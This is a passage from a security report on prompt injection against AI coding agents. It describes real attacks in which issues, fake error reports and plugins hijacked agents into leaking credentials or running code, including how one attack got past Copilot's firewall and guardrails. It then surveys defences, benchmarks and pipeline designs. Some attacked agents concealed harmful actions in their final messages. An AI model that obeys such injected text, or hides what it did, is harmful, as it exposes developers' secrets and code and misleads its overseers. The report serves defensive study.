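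The attacks on the Anthropic and Google products could start automatically when someone opened a pull request or an issue. For pull requests from a fork, the workflow also had to grant access to secrets, for example by using the privileged trigger. The attack on Copilot required a person to assign the issue to the agent first. GitHub's normal view hid part of the issue's text, so that person would see only a harmless request.

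Copilot had three additional protections. It hid credentials from the commands the agent ran, scanned the agent's changes for secrets, and restricted the agent's network connections with a firewall. Guan got past all three. The firewall could not block the last step of the attack because the agent has to send its work to GitHub.

The vendors disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, paid Guan $100 and blocked the command he had used to find the credentials. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then reopened it and paid $500. GitHub described the exposure as an architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions.

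Neither Anthropic's fix nor Google's removed the underlying weakness. Guan points out that other commands can find the same credentials. Google added instructions to the agent's prompt but left its tools unchanged, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan claims that the method still works in principle against Anthropic's repaired version, which is plausible, but he had not attempted a full attack on it.

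Anthropic's *claude code security review* states that the action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and advises users to review only trusted pull requests and require a maintainer's approval before the job runs for outsiders. The advice is sound, but like the trusted-authors setting in *GitInject*, it means that the contributions that most need a security review no longer get one automatically.

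### GitLost and the vendors' own repositories

*GitLost* shows that an agent can leak private information without running any hostile code. GitHub Agentic Workflows let a team describe an automatic job in ordinary language for an agent to carry out. In *GitLost*, Levi tested a job that answered issues in a public repository and could also read the organisation's private repositories. The test issue looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment.

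GitHub had guardrails against this, but after repeated attempts, a small change in wording got past them. The leaked file came from a test repository. The attack also depended on the team giving the agent access to other repositories. An agent that answers questions in one public project may not need that access, and removing it would have protected the private file whatever the issue contained. With it, a single job met all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta.

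A month later, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on the AI vendors' own repositories. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole CI/CD secrets with the products in their default configurations. Meged only had to open an issue from an account with no special permissions. This allowed Meged to run code on machines that served Anthropic's and Google's repositories, according to *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (Security Arsenal, 2026). At OpenAI, the issue hijacked an agent's next scheduled run.

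eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that all three companies released mitigations. Google had already fixed a similar weakness in its Gemini CLI repository after Aikido reported it. These attacks are stronger evidence than a test on a private copy because they worked against the settings and secrets the vendors actually used. They also make it harder to blame such flaws only on inexperienced customers.

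### False error reports on developers' machines

*A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes Tenet Security's "agentjacking" attack, which uses false error reports on Sentry. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent reads a supposed remedy in the false report and runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. Tenet lists cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories among the data that the code can reach.

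Tenet reported an 85% success rate in tests on agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Its test code also ran at more than 100 outside companies, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. The attack therefore worked outside the laboratory, though Tenet meant those companies no harm.

The most widely quoted figure, 2,388 exposed organisations, is the number Tenet found with valid public credentials that would let an outsider submit error reports, according to Muncaster (2026) in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. An attack also needs an agent that reads the reports and has permission to run commands, so the figure is better understood as an upper limit on how many of these organisations could have been hijacked.

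Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June and published its findings six days later. The Next Web reported that Sentry declined to fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific text. Sentry has a reasonable argument, since its service must accept reports from programs running on strangers' computers. It could mark those reports more clearly as outside text, but the harness controls what an agent may do after reading them.

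Other findings from July concern the material that developers give their agents. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that text hidden in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects, could make an agent access sensitive data with a developer's permissions. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration on Claude Code by Mozilla's 0DIN, which researches AI security, showing that an apparently clean repository could expose a developer to remote control and stolen credentials. Neither finding is a report of an actual break-in.

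### Discoverers with something to sell

Aikido, Tenet, Noma and Novee are security companies. Aikido recommends its own scanner as the first way to check for PromptPwnd, though it also published free detection rules. Tenet argues that Agentjacking can now be stopped only at the agent's runtime, and it released a tool to do that.

Commercial interest is a reason to distrust claims of being first, estimates of how many companies are exposed, and assurances that existing products offer no protection. It matters less for flaws that a vendor has confirmed, as Anthropic, Google and GitHub did with Guan's findings and Cline did with Khan's. Some evidence also comes from outside the industry. Friendly Fire came from a policy research organisation, and it needed no plugins or instruction files, according to the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*.

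Some flaws in coding agents do not involve prompt injection. In September, the company Air Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed plugins. Plugin marketplaces approve one exact version of a plugin's code. The agents requested that version but did not check that they had received it, so a plugin's owner could substitute different code. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that a one-line check fixes the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by 21 September. Microsoft had not, and Google did not plan to because it was retiring Gemini CLI.

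An ordinary program can reliably prevent Plugin4Shell by comparing two versions, because the attack did not require misleading a model. The fixes for Comment and Control and Agentjacking blocked a particular command or text, and an attacker can look for one that isn't blocked.

### What the cases have in common

In every case in the table, an outsider could supply text to an agent that had more access than its task required. Cline's agent did not need a shell to label issues, and the agent in GitLost did not need private files to answer a public question. In the CI/CD cases, the outsider could often start the agent as well. Agentjacking required a developer to ask the agent for help, but this was likely to happen because fixing reported errors is part of a developer's job.

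In PromptPwnd, Comment and Control, and GitLost, agents could also publish secrets in a public issue, comment or pull request. Even without posting publicly, the attacker at Cline could use the shared cache to reach the release job, and Agentjacking could send data directly from the developer's computer. Blocking agents' public comments would therefore stop only some of these attacks.

None of the six cases is known to have involved one agent passing a hostile instruction to another. Novee's attack on OpenAI came closest, since an issue affected a later scheduled run, but that is different from misleading an orchestrator or another agent. These incidents neither confirm nor contradict the laboratory results on control-flow hijacking. Attackers had little reason to try such an elaborate attack when a single agent already had a shell, secrets or access to private files.

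The attack on Cline spread through a pipeline, passing from an agent to an ordinary release job through a cache. It involved no messages between agents, so a company that monitored only those messages would have missed it.

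## Can models and filters learn to ignore injected instructions?

After several of these incidents, vendors blocked a single command or hostile text, which does little against the next attack. Researchers have worked on more general defences. Some get the model to ignore instructions in outside text, however they are worded, and others use a separate program to catch hostile text or dangerous actions. These defences have made attacks less likely to succeed, but persistent attackers still find texts that work.

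### Marking text from outside

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, alters outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the rest of the prompt. The harness can put markers before and after the text, insert a special character between the words, or encode the whole text. The system prompt then tells the model not to follow instructions in text altered this way.

Any developer can add spotlighting without retraining the model. But the mark is just text, so it works only if the model follows the rule about marked content. In the CAI tests, the framework labelled a hostile page as data, but the agent still prepared to run a command from it.

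### Training models to rank and separate instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on examples in which instructions from sources of different rank agreed or conflicted. The model learned to follow a lower-ranking instruction if it was consistent with the higher-ranking ones, and to ignore it otherwise. OpenAI's current ranking of five roles follows the same principle.

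This is difficult to apply in software work, where installation guides and error messages rank low but often contain advice that the agent needs. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's task, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to serve it.

*StruQ*, by Chen and colleagues, returned to separate fields for instructions and data, an approach that had failed to stop injections in 2022. In its version, an ordinary program marks the boundary between the fields with reserved tokens and removes any imitations from outside text, so an attacker cannot fake the boundary. The researchers also trained the model on examples with an injected instruction in the data field, where the correct answer followed only the instruction field. Unlike a database, though, the model still receives both fields as one sequence, so how well it keeps them apart depends on its training.

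The same group's *SecAlign* also shows the model which answers to avoid. Each training example contains an injection and two answers, one to the user's instruction and one to the attacker's. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Meta later provided SecAlign-70B, a model trained this way, for the public contest described below.

### Filters on text and actions

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as safe and unsafe. Developers can use one to check text before the agent reads it, or to check each action before the harness carries it out. A classifier that checks actions only has to recognise the result of an attack, not the attack itself. But this adds work at every step, and some harmful actions, such as installing a malicious package, look like legitimate ones.

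Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several of these defences on six models in *SKILLSHIELD*, using RedCode, a benchmark of requests to run harmful commands or write malware. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that looks for 14 categories of harmful content, reduced the share of harmful commands that agents carried out from 67.4% to 42.7%.

Another classifier, Prompt Guard 2, reacted to the form of a request more than to its content. When requests were plainly worded, agents carried out 67.6% of the harmful commands, about as many as with no defence. When the researchers put the same requests into a known jailbreak template, the classifier caught nearly all of them. A filter's score therefore depends heavily on which attacks the testers choose.

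### SkillShield: security rules for coding agents

Wu and colleagues' own defence is a set of written rules that they call a skill. A model analyses known attacks and writes a skill of up to 10,000 characters, with descriptions of warning signs and instructions to refuse. The harness adds the skill to the system prompt at the start of each session. The researchers used half of the RedCode cases to write the skills and the other half to test them.

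| Defence | Harmful commands carried out | Severity of malware written (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 3.37 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7% | 1.40 |
| One skill for all kinds of attack | 43.6% | 0.58 |
| One skill for each group of related attacks | 36.2% | Not tested |
| One skill for each kind of attack | 14.5% | 0.42 |

The last row is a best case, because the operator has to know what kind of attack to expect before the session starts. The third row is more realistic for an agent that does general software work. In that row, SkillShield matched Llama Guard on harmful commands and did better on malware, without needing a second model.

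The broader skills did worse partly because the model that wrote them lost useful detail when it merged the rules. When the researchers instead joined the specific skills for a group and cut the result to the same length, the rate for groups fell from 36.2% to 26.5%. Concrete rules about particular commands and file paths seem worth keeping.

Agents with the skills in the table refused an average of only 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks. Fu and colleagues' detailed policy blocked far more legitimate work, but they tested it on requests they had chosen to resemble attacks. Few of the ordinary tasks would have looked suspicious, so the two results don't show that SkillShield is better at distinguishing attacks from legitimate requests.

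Wu and colleagues also didn't measure whether agents with a skill could still finish their tasks. With a general skill based on recorded failures, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of the harmful requests but completed just 7.4% of them, compared with 67.3% without a defence. The skill may have made the model worse at using its tools in general, in which case legitimate work would suffer too. Excluding GPT-oss-120B, attackers' average success rate against that skill rises from 40.1% to 46.7%.

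The main limitation is that the harmful requests came directly from the user. The researchers make no separate claim about instructions in issues, files or tool output, which are the usual routes for prompt injection. Their comparison with spotlighting is also uninformative, because the requests contained no outside text to mark. They tried two ways of disguising the requests but did not adapt either one to the skills. Under one disguise, 47.8% of attacks succeeded against the general skill based on recorded failures, compared with 43.2% against Llama Guard.

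### A public contest against 13 models

The contest that NIST described tested the models themselves. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the contest with a prize pool of $40,000. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

The contest had 41 scenarios, 15 of them with coding agents. In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task and about to read text an attacker could plausibly control, such as a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. The participant wrote the hostile part of that text. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action, such as adding a backdoor to the code, and its final message gave no sign of this. The organisers asked vendors to switch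 off their filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have similar scores on a difficult science test, so general ability doesn't explain the gap between them. Across all the models, those with higher scores on that test were only slightly more resistant, and the relationship could be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training methods matter more than general ability.

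SecAlign-70B was in the less resistant group, despite its special training. The contest didn't include the same model without that training, so it can't show how much the training helped.

Attacks on coding agents succeeded in 2.51% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for agents that operate a computer through its screen and 4.82% for agents that use other tools. The researchers built the coding scenarios from records of real sessions, and they suggest that these attacks succeeded less often because the models' safety training had included similar material. If so, the coding result may be the most realistic of the three.

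The contest made attacks easier than in real life because participants could read the whole conversation before writing the hostile text and knew which action the agent had to take. But an attack also had to be hidden to count as a success, which lowered the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. For Opus 4.5, the published figures imply harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts, four times the headline rate. The rate of harmful actions is more relevant to an automated pipeline, where there may be nobody to read the agent's final message.

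Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the contest and advised on its design, and several Anthropic employees co-wrote the paper. Participants saw the models under random names, so they probably did not go easier on one company's models.

### What newer models achieve

AI companies publish the results of injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table shows figures from these cards as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The Gemini figure comes from a follow-up to the contest, in which the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model.

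| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | Unclear | 2.09% |
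| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | Unclear | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | Unclear | Unclear | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Indirect injection | Unclear | Unclear | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect injection | Unclear | Unclear | 2.94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Replayed contest attacks | 1 | Off | 16% |

These rates can't be used to rank the models. The rate for Opus 4.6 alone ranges from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the setting and the number of attempts. Opus 4.8 looks more vulnerable in coding tests than the older Opus 4.6, but a harder test could explain the difference. The replay also used only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, which is why Gemini 3 Pro's rate looks so high. On the same attacks, the rate was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

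The meaning of Fable 5's 0.41% also depends on how Anthropic counted. If it is the success rate per attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts could succeed in as many as 56% of scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far more secure.

OpenAI ran its tests with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find attacks. When GPT-Red acted as the user, about 0.05% of its attacks on Sol succeeded. The far higher rates for indirect injection suggest that models are worse at rejecting instructions in material they need for their task, although the two tests may differ in other ways. Terra, the cheaper model from Wang and Mannby's experiment, was slightly more resistant than Sol. In the Claude family, by contrast, the larger models did better in the contest.

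Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more cautious, reporting similar or better results on every injection test. However, Opus 5.5 is more likely than Opus 5 to follow hostile instructions in text that users paste in themselves, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026). Developers often paste error messages and logs into coding agents, and the model may treat this text as the user's own words.

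Teaching cheap models to ignore injected instructions could matter more for pipelines than teaching expensive ones, because companies often use cheap models to read large amounts of outside text. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports such an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Why a low success rate is not a guarantee

Defences that stop a fixed set of attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks got past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. A fixed test measures how a defence handles existing texts, often of the same kinds its designers used to build it.

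A fixed set of attacks can miss vulnerabilities that people find by attacking a model directly. Participants who attacked Claude Opus 4.5 directly succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and the attacks they found worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. But replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, had a success rate of 0% on Opus 4.5, so a company that tested it only with those attacks would have wrongly concluded that it was secure.

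A low average success rate also understates how reliably a working attack can be reused, because most of the contest's attempts were failed experiments. Once participants had found a text that worked on a Claude or GPT model, it worked again on the same model at least half the time. An attacker can search for such a text on a private copy of the agent and then use it on a real target. Successful texts can also work across many scenarios and models. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

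The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end of the contest, which gave no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2025), said there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". Models have improved since then, but none of these measurements disproves his claim if "secure" means that no attack works.

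Lowering the attack success rate is still valuable. An attacker needs about 12 attempts per success at a rate of 8.5%, and about 200 at 0.5%. The extra attempts take time and money, and if the attacker has to make them on the real target, defenders have more chances to notice. Many attackers will give up or look for an easier target.

Other defenses can lower the success rate of attacks further. If a model follows 1% of hostile instructions and a separate check stops 90% of the resulting actions, only one attack in a thousand gets through, provided the two fail independently. But the text that misleads the model may also mislead the check. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Restricting what the agent is allowed to do is a more dependable second layer, because an ordinary program can enforce the restriction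 regardless of what the model has read.

### Why filters miss messages between agents

The contest tested single agents, each reading one hostile text. In a pipeline, most agents read what other agents have written. Wu and colleagues point out that an input filter protects only the channels it is installed on. If a filter on incoming issues misses an attack, the triage agent's summary can carry it to the other agents unchecked.

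Spotlighting has the same problem, because the mark on the issue disappears when the triage agent paraphrases the text. Training a model to rank instructions by source may even help the attacker here. The stranger's request began as low-ranking outside text, but it reaches the coder as an assignment from the orchestrator, and the coder's model has learned to follow those assignments.

A company could put a filter on every link between agents, but this would take more computing time and cause more false alarms. Agents in a team constantly give each other instructions, so an instruction between them is less suspicious than one in a web page, which rarely needs to tell an agent what to do. The filter would have to determine whether each instruction served the user's original task, and it may not have enough information to do so. A false status report is even harder to catch because it may contain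 no instruction at all.

The harness could instead keep the mark on everything derived from outside text, including summaries and assignments. In a public project, the mark would soon cover most of the pipeline's work, since nearly every task starts with a bug report. An orchestrator that ignored all requests in marked text could not get bugs fixed.

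## How can a pipeline limit the damage when an agent is fooled?

A mark on outside text can warn the model, and an ordinary program can also use it to decide what an agent may do after reading the text. For example, the program could let an agent that has read a stranger's bug report edit a working copy but stop it from publishing a release, even if the report has fooled the model.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this standard, so their design patterns restrict what each agent can do.

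### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL is a system that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025. In CaMeL, one model writes the whole plan before any model reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder:

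1. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the program calls a quarantined model. This model reads the email but has no tools, and it has to answer in a fixed format, in this case an email address.
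4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from the answer inherits the tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of rules. If the address is not one the user already trusts, the interpreter can ask the user before sending anything.

The privileged model never sees the email, so a sentence in the email cannot add a step to the plan. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023, but in his version a hostile email could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the system would send the message there. CaMeL's tags and rules are meant to prevent this.

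*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections while keeping task performance comparable in AgentDojo, whose tasks simulate office work, banking, travel booking and team chat. Shi, He and colleagues, who present a different defence in *Progent* (2025), object that CaMeL reduces utility and requires changes to the agent's internal design. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and that users who are asked for approval too often may start approving everything.

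Debugging is poorly suited to a plan written in advance because the right repair depends on which file is at fault and on the error message. The planner lacks this information, so it can only prepare a branch for each possibility. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans contained an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that were not restricted to a plan written in advance.

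Foerster and colleagues also describe an attack that remains possible, which they call branch steering. The attacker can't add steps to the program but can influence which of the prepared steps it takes. For instance, a fake cookie notice on a web page can lead the quarantined model to give a false answer, and the program then follows a branch that suits the attacker.

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a plan that lacks a required approval may fail after most of the work is done. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it starts. A software team could use this check to reject any plan that could lead to a release without a review. The check treats loops as if they could repeat any number of times, so it may also reject safe plans.

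### FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity: labels on data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the model plan one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which records whether an outsider could have written it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it.

Combining data makes the labels stricter. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read document x, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read document y, then only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. For authorship, the sets add up, because anyone who could write to either document could have influenced the summary. With R for permitted readers and W for possible writers:

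R(summary) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

W(summary) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, since nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced it. Before each tool call, an ordinary program can then check that any action with serious consequences is based on trusted data and that information goes only to people allowed to read it.

These rules would stop most work if applied strictly, because a single bug report would make the rest of the session untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in named variables outside the model's context. The model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its content, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the content in a restricted format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among eight labels carries at most three. Such answers are too small to hold an instruction,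 so a team may decide to let the main model act on them, although they can still be wrong.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a similar division of work. A trusted agent has the user's permissions but sees only reference numbers in place of untrusted data. An untrusted agent with few or no permissions reads the data.

Prompt Flow Integrity differs mainly in how it handles a user who wants the agent to follow outside text, such as a program's installation guide. The trusted agent can ask to treat the guide as instructions. The system then shows the user the text and its source, and continues only if the user approves. It also alerts the user when untrusted data is about to enter a sensitive tool call or the final answer.

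### Progent and IsolateGPT: limits on tools and components

Progent restricts tool calls but does not track data. A model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted calls, with conditions on their arguments, and an ordinary program blocks every other call. For example, the list might let the agent send chat messages, but only to Alice.

The agent may need more permissions as it learns about the task, and an attacker may try to obtain them in the same way. When the model proposes a new list of allowed calls, Progent uses a logic solver to check whether the new list allows any call that the current one does not. If it does, the change needs approval. Otherwise, Progent applies it automatically.

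*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) isolates third-party apps from one another by giving each its own model and memory. Apps can exchange messages only through a central hub, in predefined formats, and usually with the user's permission. The hub makes its own plan from the user's request and adds a warning when an app requests something outside that plan.

### Measured security and utility

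The table gives the main results for these four systems. The first three were tested on AgentDojo and the fourth on an extended version of InjecAgent, so the rows are not a ranking.

| System | Attacks without it | Attacks with it | Legitimate work | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with its rules | 152 injections succeeded | 0 | Completed tasks fell from 84% to 50% | Somebody has to label the data sources |
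| Prompt Flow Integrity | 81% of tasks affected | 0%, counting every alert as a stopped attack | Completed tasks fell from 81% to 62% | 1.49 alerts per task, 88% higher model costs |
| Progent | 39.9% succeeded | 1.0% | About the same | Approval for 6% of changes to the list |
| IsolateGPT | 20.2% succeeded | 7.6% led to a request for permission | About the same | 85% higher costs in a sample of queries |

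FIDES's count of zero successful injections shows that the rules work when the labels are right. Costa and colleagues labeled a data field as untrusted whenever the benchmark contained an attack through it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly labeled as trusted. Their count also excludes attacks that only changed the text of a message or caused an action the rules permitted. With the rules switched off, 21 injections succeeded, so hiding data in variables was not enough by itself.

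In the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent was under the same rules and completed about 42%. Compared with an unprotected agent, FIDES lowered the completion rate from 84% to 50%, averaged equally over the four kinds of task. A better model, OpenAI's o1, made better use of the variables and widened the lead over the basic agent to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were banking tasks that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A coding agent that works from a bug report has to do much the same.

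Prompt Flow Integrity's result of zero successful attacks depends on the user, because Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped once an alert appeared, even though a real user might have approved the action. In a separate test on 19 shell tasks, which are closer to software work, completion fell from 89% to 68%. Model costs almost quadrupled, partly because the trusted agent kept trying new commands when the untrusted agent could not answer a question.

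Progent's 1.0% attack success rate mainly shows that the model wrote good lists. It is not evidence that the solver works, because Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every expansion, and the solver's check therefore blocked nothing in that test. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

IsolateGPT did much worse when Kim and colleagues built and tested their own version. Attacks still affected 72% of AgentDojo tasks and 84% of the shell tasks. Isolating apps from each other does not stop an injection from misusing the app it arrived through, so it would do little to protect a coding agent that keeps its shell, files and passwords in one component.

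### Which designs suit coding?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns. The last column of the table applies them to the example pipeline.

| Pattern | How it works | Where it could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Labelling issues |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | The order of the pipeline's stages |
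| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | Sorting a large number of issues |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside text for a model that has tools | Extracting facts from documentation |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Routine jobs with predictable steps |
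| Context minimisation | The system removes a request from the context once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Answering common questions |

None of these patterns fits the repair itself well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a dual-LLM design the safest for a software agent. In this design, the quarantined model turns outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, for instance with names of at most 30 characters, so the coding agent loses all explanations and examples. A bug report would lose even more, because its free text describes what went wrong. Plan-then-execute fits poorly because it fixes the plan in advance, and a debugging agent has to change its plan when a test fails.

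The practical alternative is to let the coder read hostile text but remove nearly everything it could misuse. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision.

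The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but also covers harmful changes. A coding agent has to read bug reports and change code, so under this rule it should not have access to private data. It still isn't safe, because it can add a vulnerability to a public library without knowing any secrets.

### Sandboxes, network limits and human approval

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files a program can open and which computers it can contact. Codex's default settings, for example, confine the agent to its workspace and block network access. These limits don't depend on the model's behavior, so they still work after a successful injection.

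An attacker can still use whatever a sandbox permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can send data out in a plausible message. Comment and Control got past Copilot's firewall in the same way, by using GitHub, which the firewall allowed. A sandbox also doesn't check the code that leaves it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a hijacked agent can leave a harmful web request or package in the code for the developer to run later.

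The same trick defeats a person who approves commands one at a time. Even without it, only 13.6% of Claude Code users in the Anthropic study rejected a clearly dangerous command. If users judged Prompt Flow Integrity's alerts equally badly, most of the attacks counted as stopped would succeed. The alerts show the suspicious text and its source, which may help. But at 1.49 alerts per task, a pipeline with 100 tasks a day would produce about 149 alerts, and few people would read them all carefully.

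Labels can reduce that number, because the harness can let an agent proceed without asking when no untrusted data is involved. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents with label tracking needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human interventions than a basic agent without it, and completed as many tasks. A planner designed to avoid breaking the rules reduced interventions by up to 2.9 times. A team can reserve human review for the few steps that are hard to undo, such as the merge that OWASP wants a person to approve.

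### What several agents add

In a pipeline, a label is useful only if it survives each handoff, including summaries and assignments. The harness should attach it, because Cao and Dou found that models sometimes damage such records when copying them.

The orchestrator can avoid much of the problem by passing on a reference. For example, it can tell the coder to fix issue 412 without reading the issue, just as FIDES passes a variable. The coder then opens the original, and the harness labels everything the coder produces from it.

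Each subagent should also have its own limited credentials. If it uses the orchestrator's, anyone who fools the subagent gains the orchestrator's authority. Kim and colleagues use access tokens that can restrict an agent to certain files or to read-only access.

Limiting each agent separately is not enough if agents can ask each other for help, because control-flow hijacking exploits those requests. The harness therefore has to check where a request came from as well as which agent would carry it out. For this reason, Progent can apply one list of permitted calls to a whole team of agents. Shi and colleagues tested this on a coordinator with six specialists, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. All the agents worked for the same user on everyday tasks, so the result may not apply to a software pipeline.

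### The example pipeline, redesigned

The next table applies these principles to the example pipeline. The result is an illustration and has no measured success rate.

| Part of the pipeline | What it now reads | What it now holds | What it can now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Issues and comments | An account that can only set labels | Choose labels and fill in a form with fixed options |
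| Orchestrator | The form, the owner's instruction file, status codes | The task ledger | Start the next stage in a fixed order |
| Coder | The issue, the public repository, the owner's instruction file, saved documentation, error messages | A disposable copy of the public code | Edit files, run commands offline, submit a proposed change |
| Reviewer | The change, the original issue, the owner's instruction file | No credentials | Report problems or block the change |
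| Tester | The change, test results, logs | A disposable database with invented data | Run tests offline |
| Maintainer (a person) | The change, the issue, the agents' findings, the test program's own output | The right to merge | Accept or reject the change |
| Release job (an ordinary program) | The merged code and its own configuration | A temporary publishing credential and the signing key | Publish a version after a person approves it |

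The biggest change is that the orchestrator can no longer merge code. Since it makes no irreversible decisions, it doesn't need the text of the stranger's issue. The reviewer and the maintainer, who judge the change, get the original issue.

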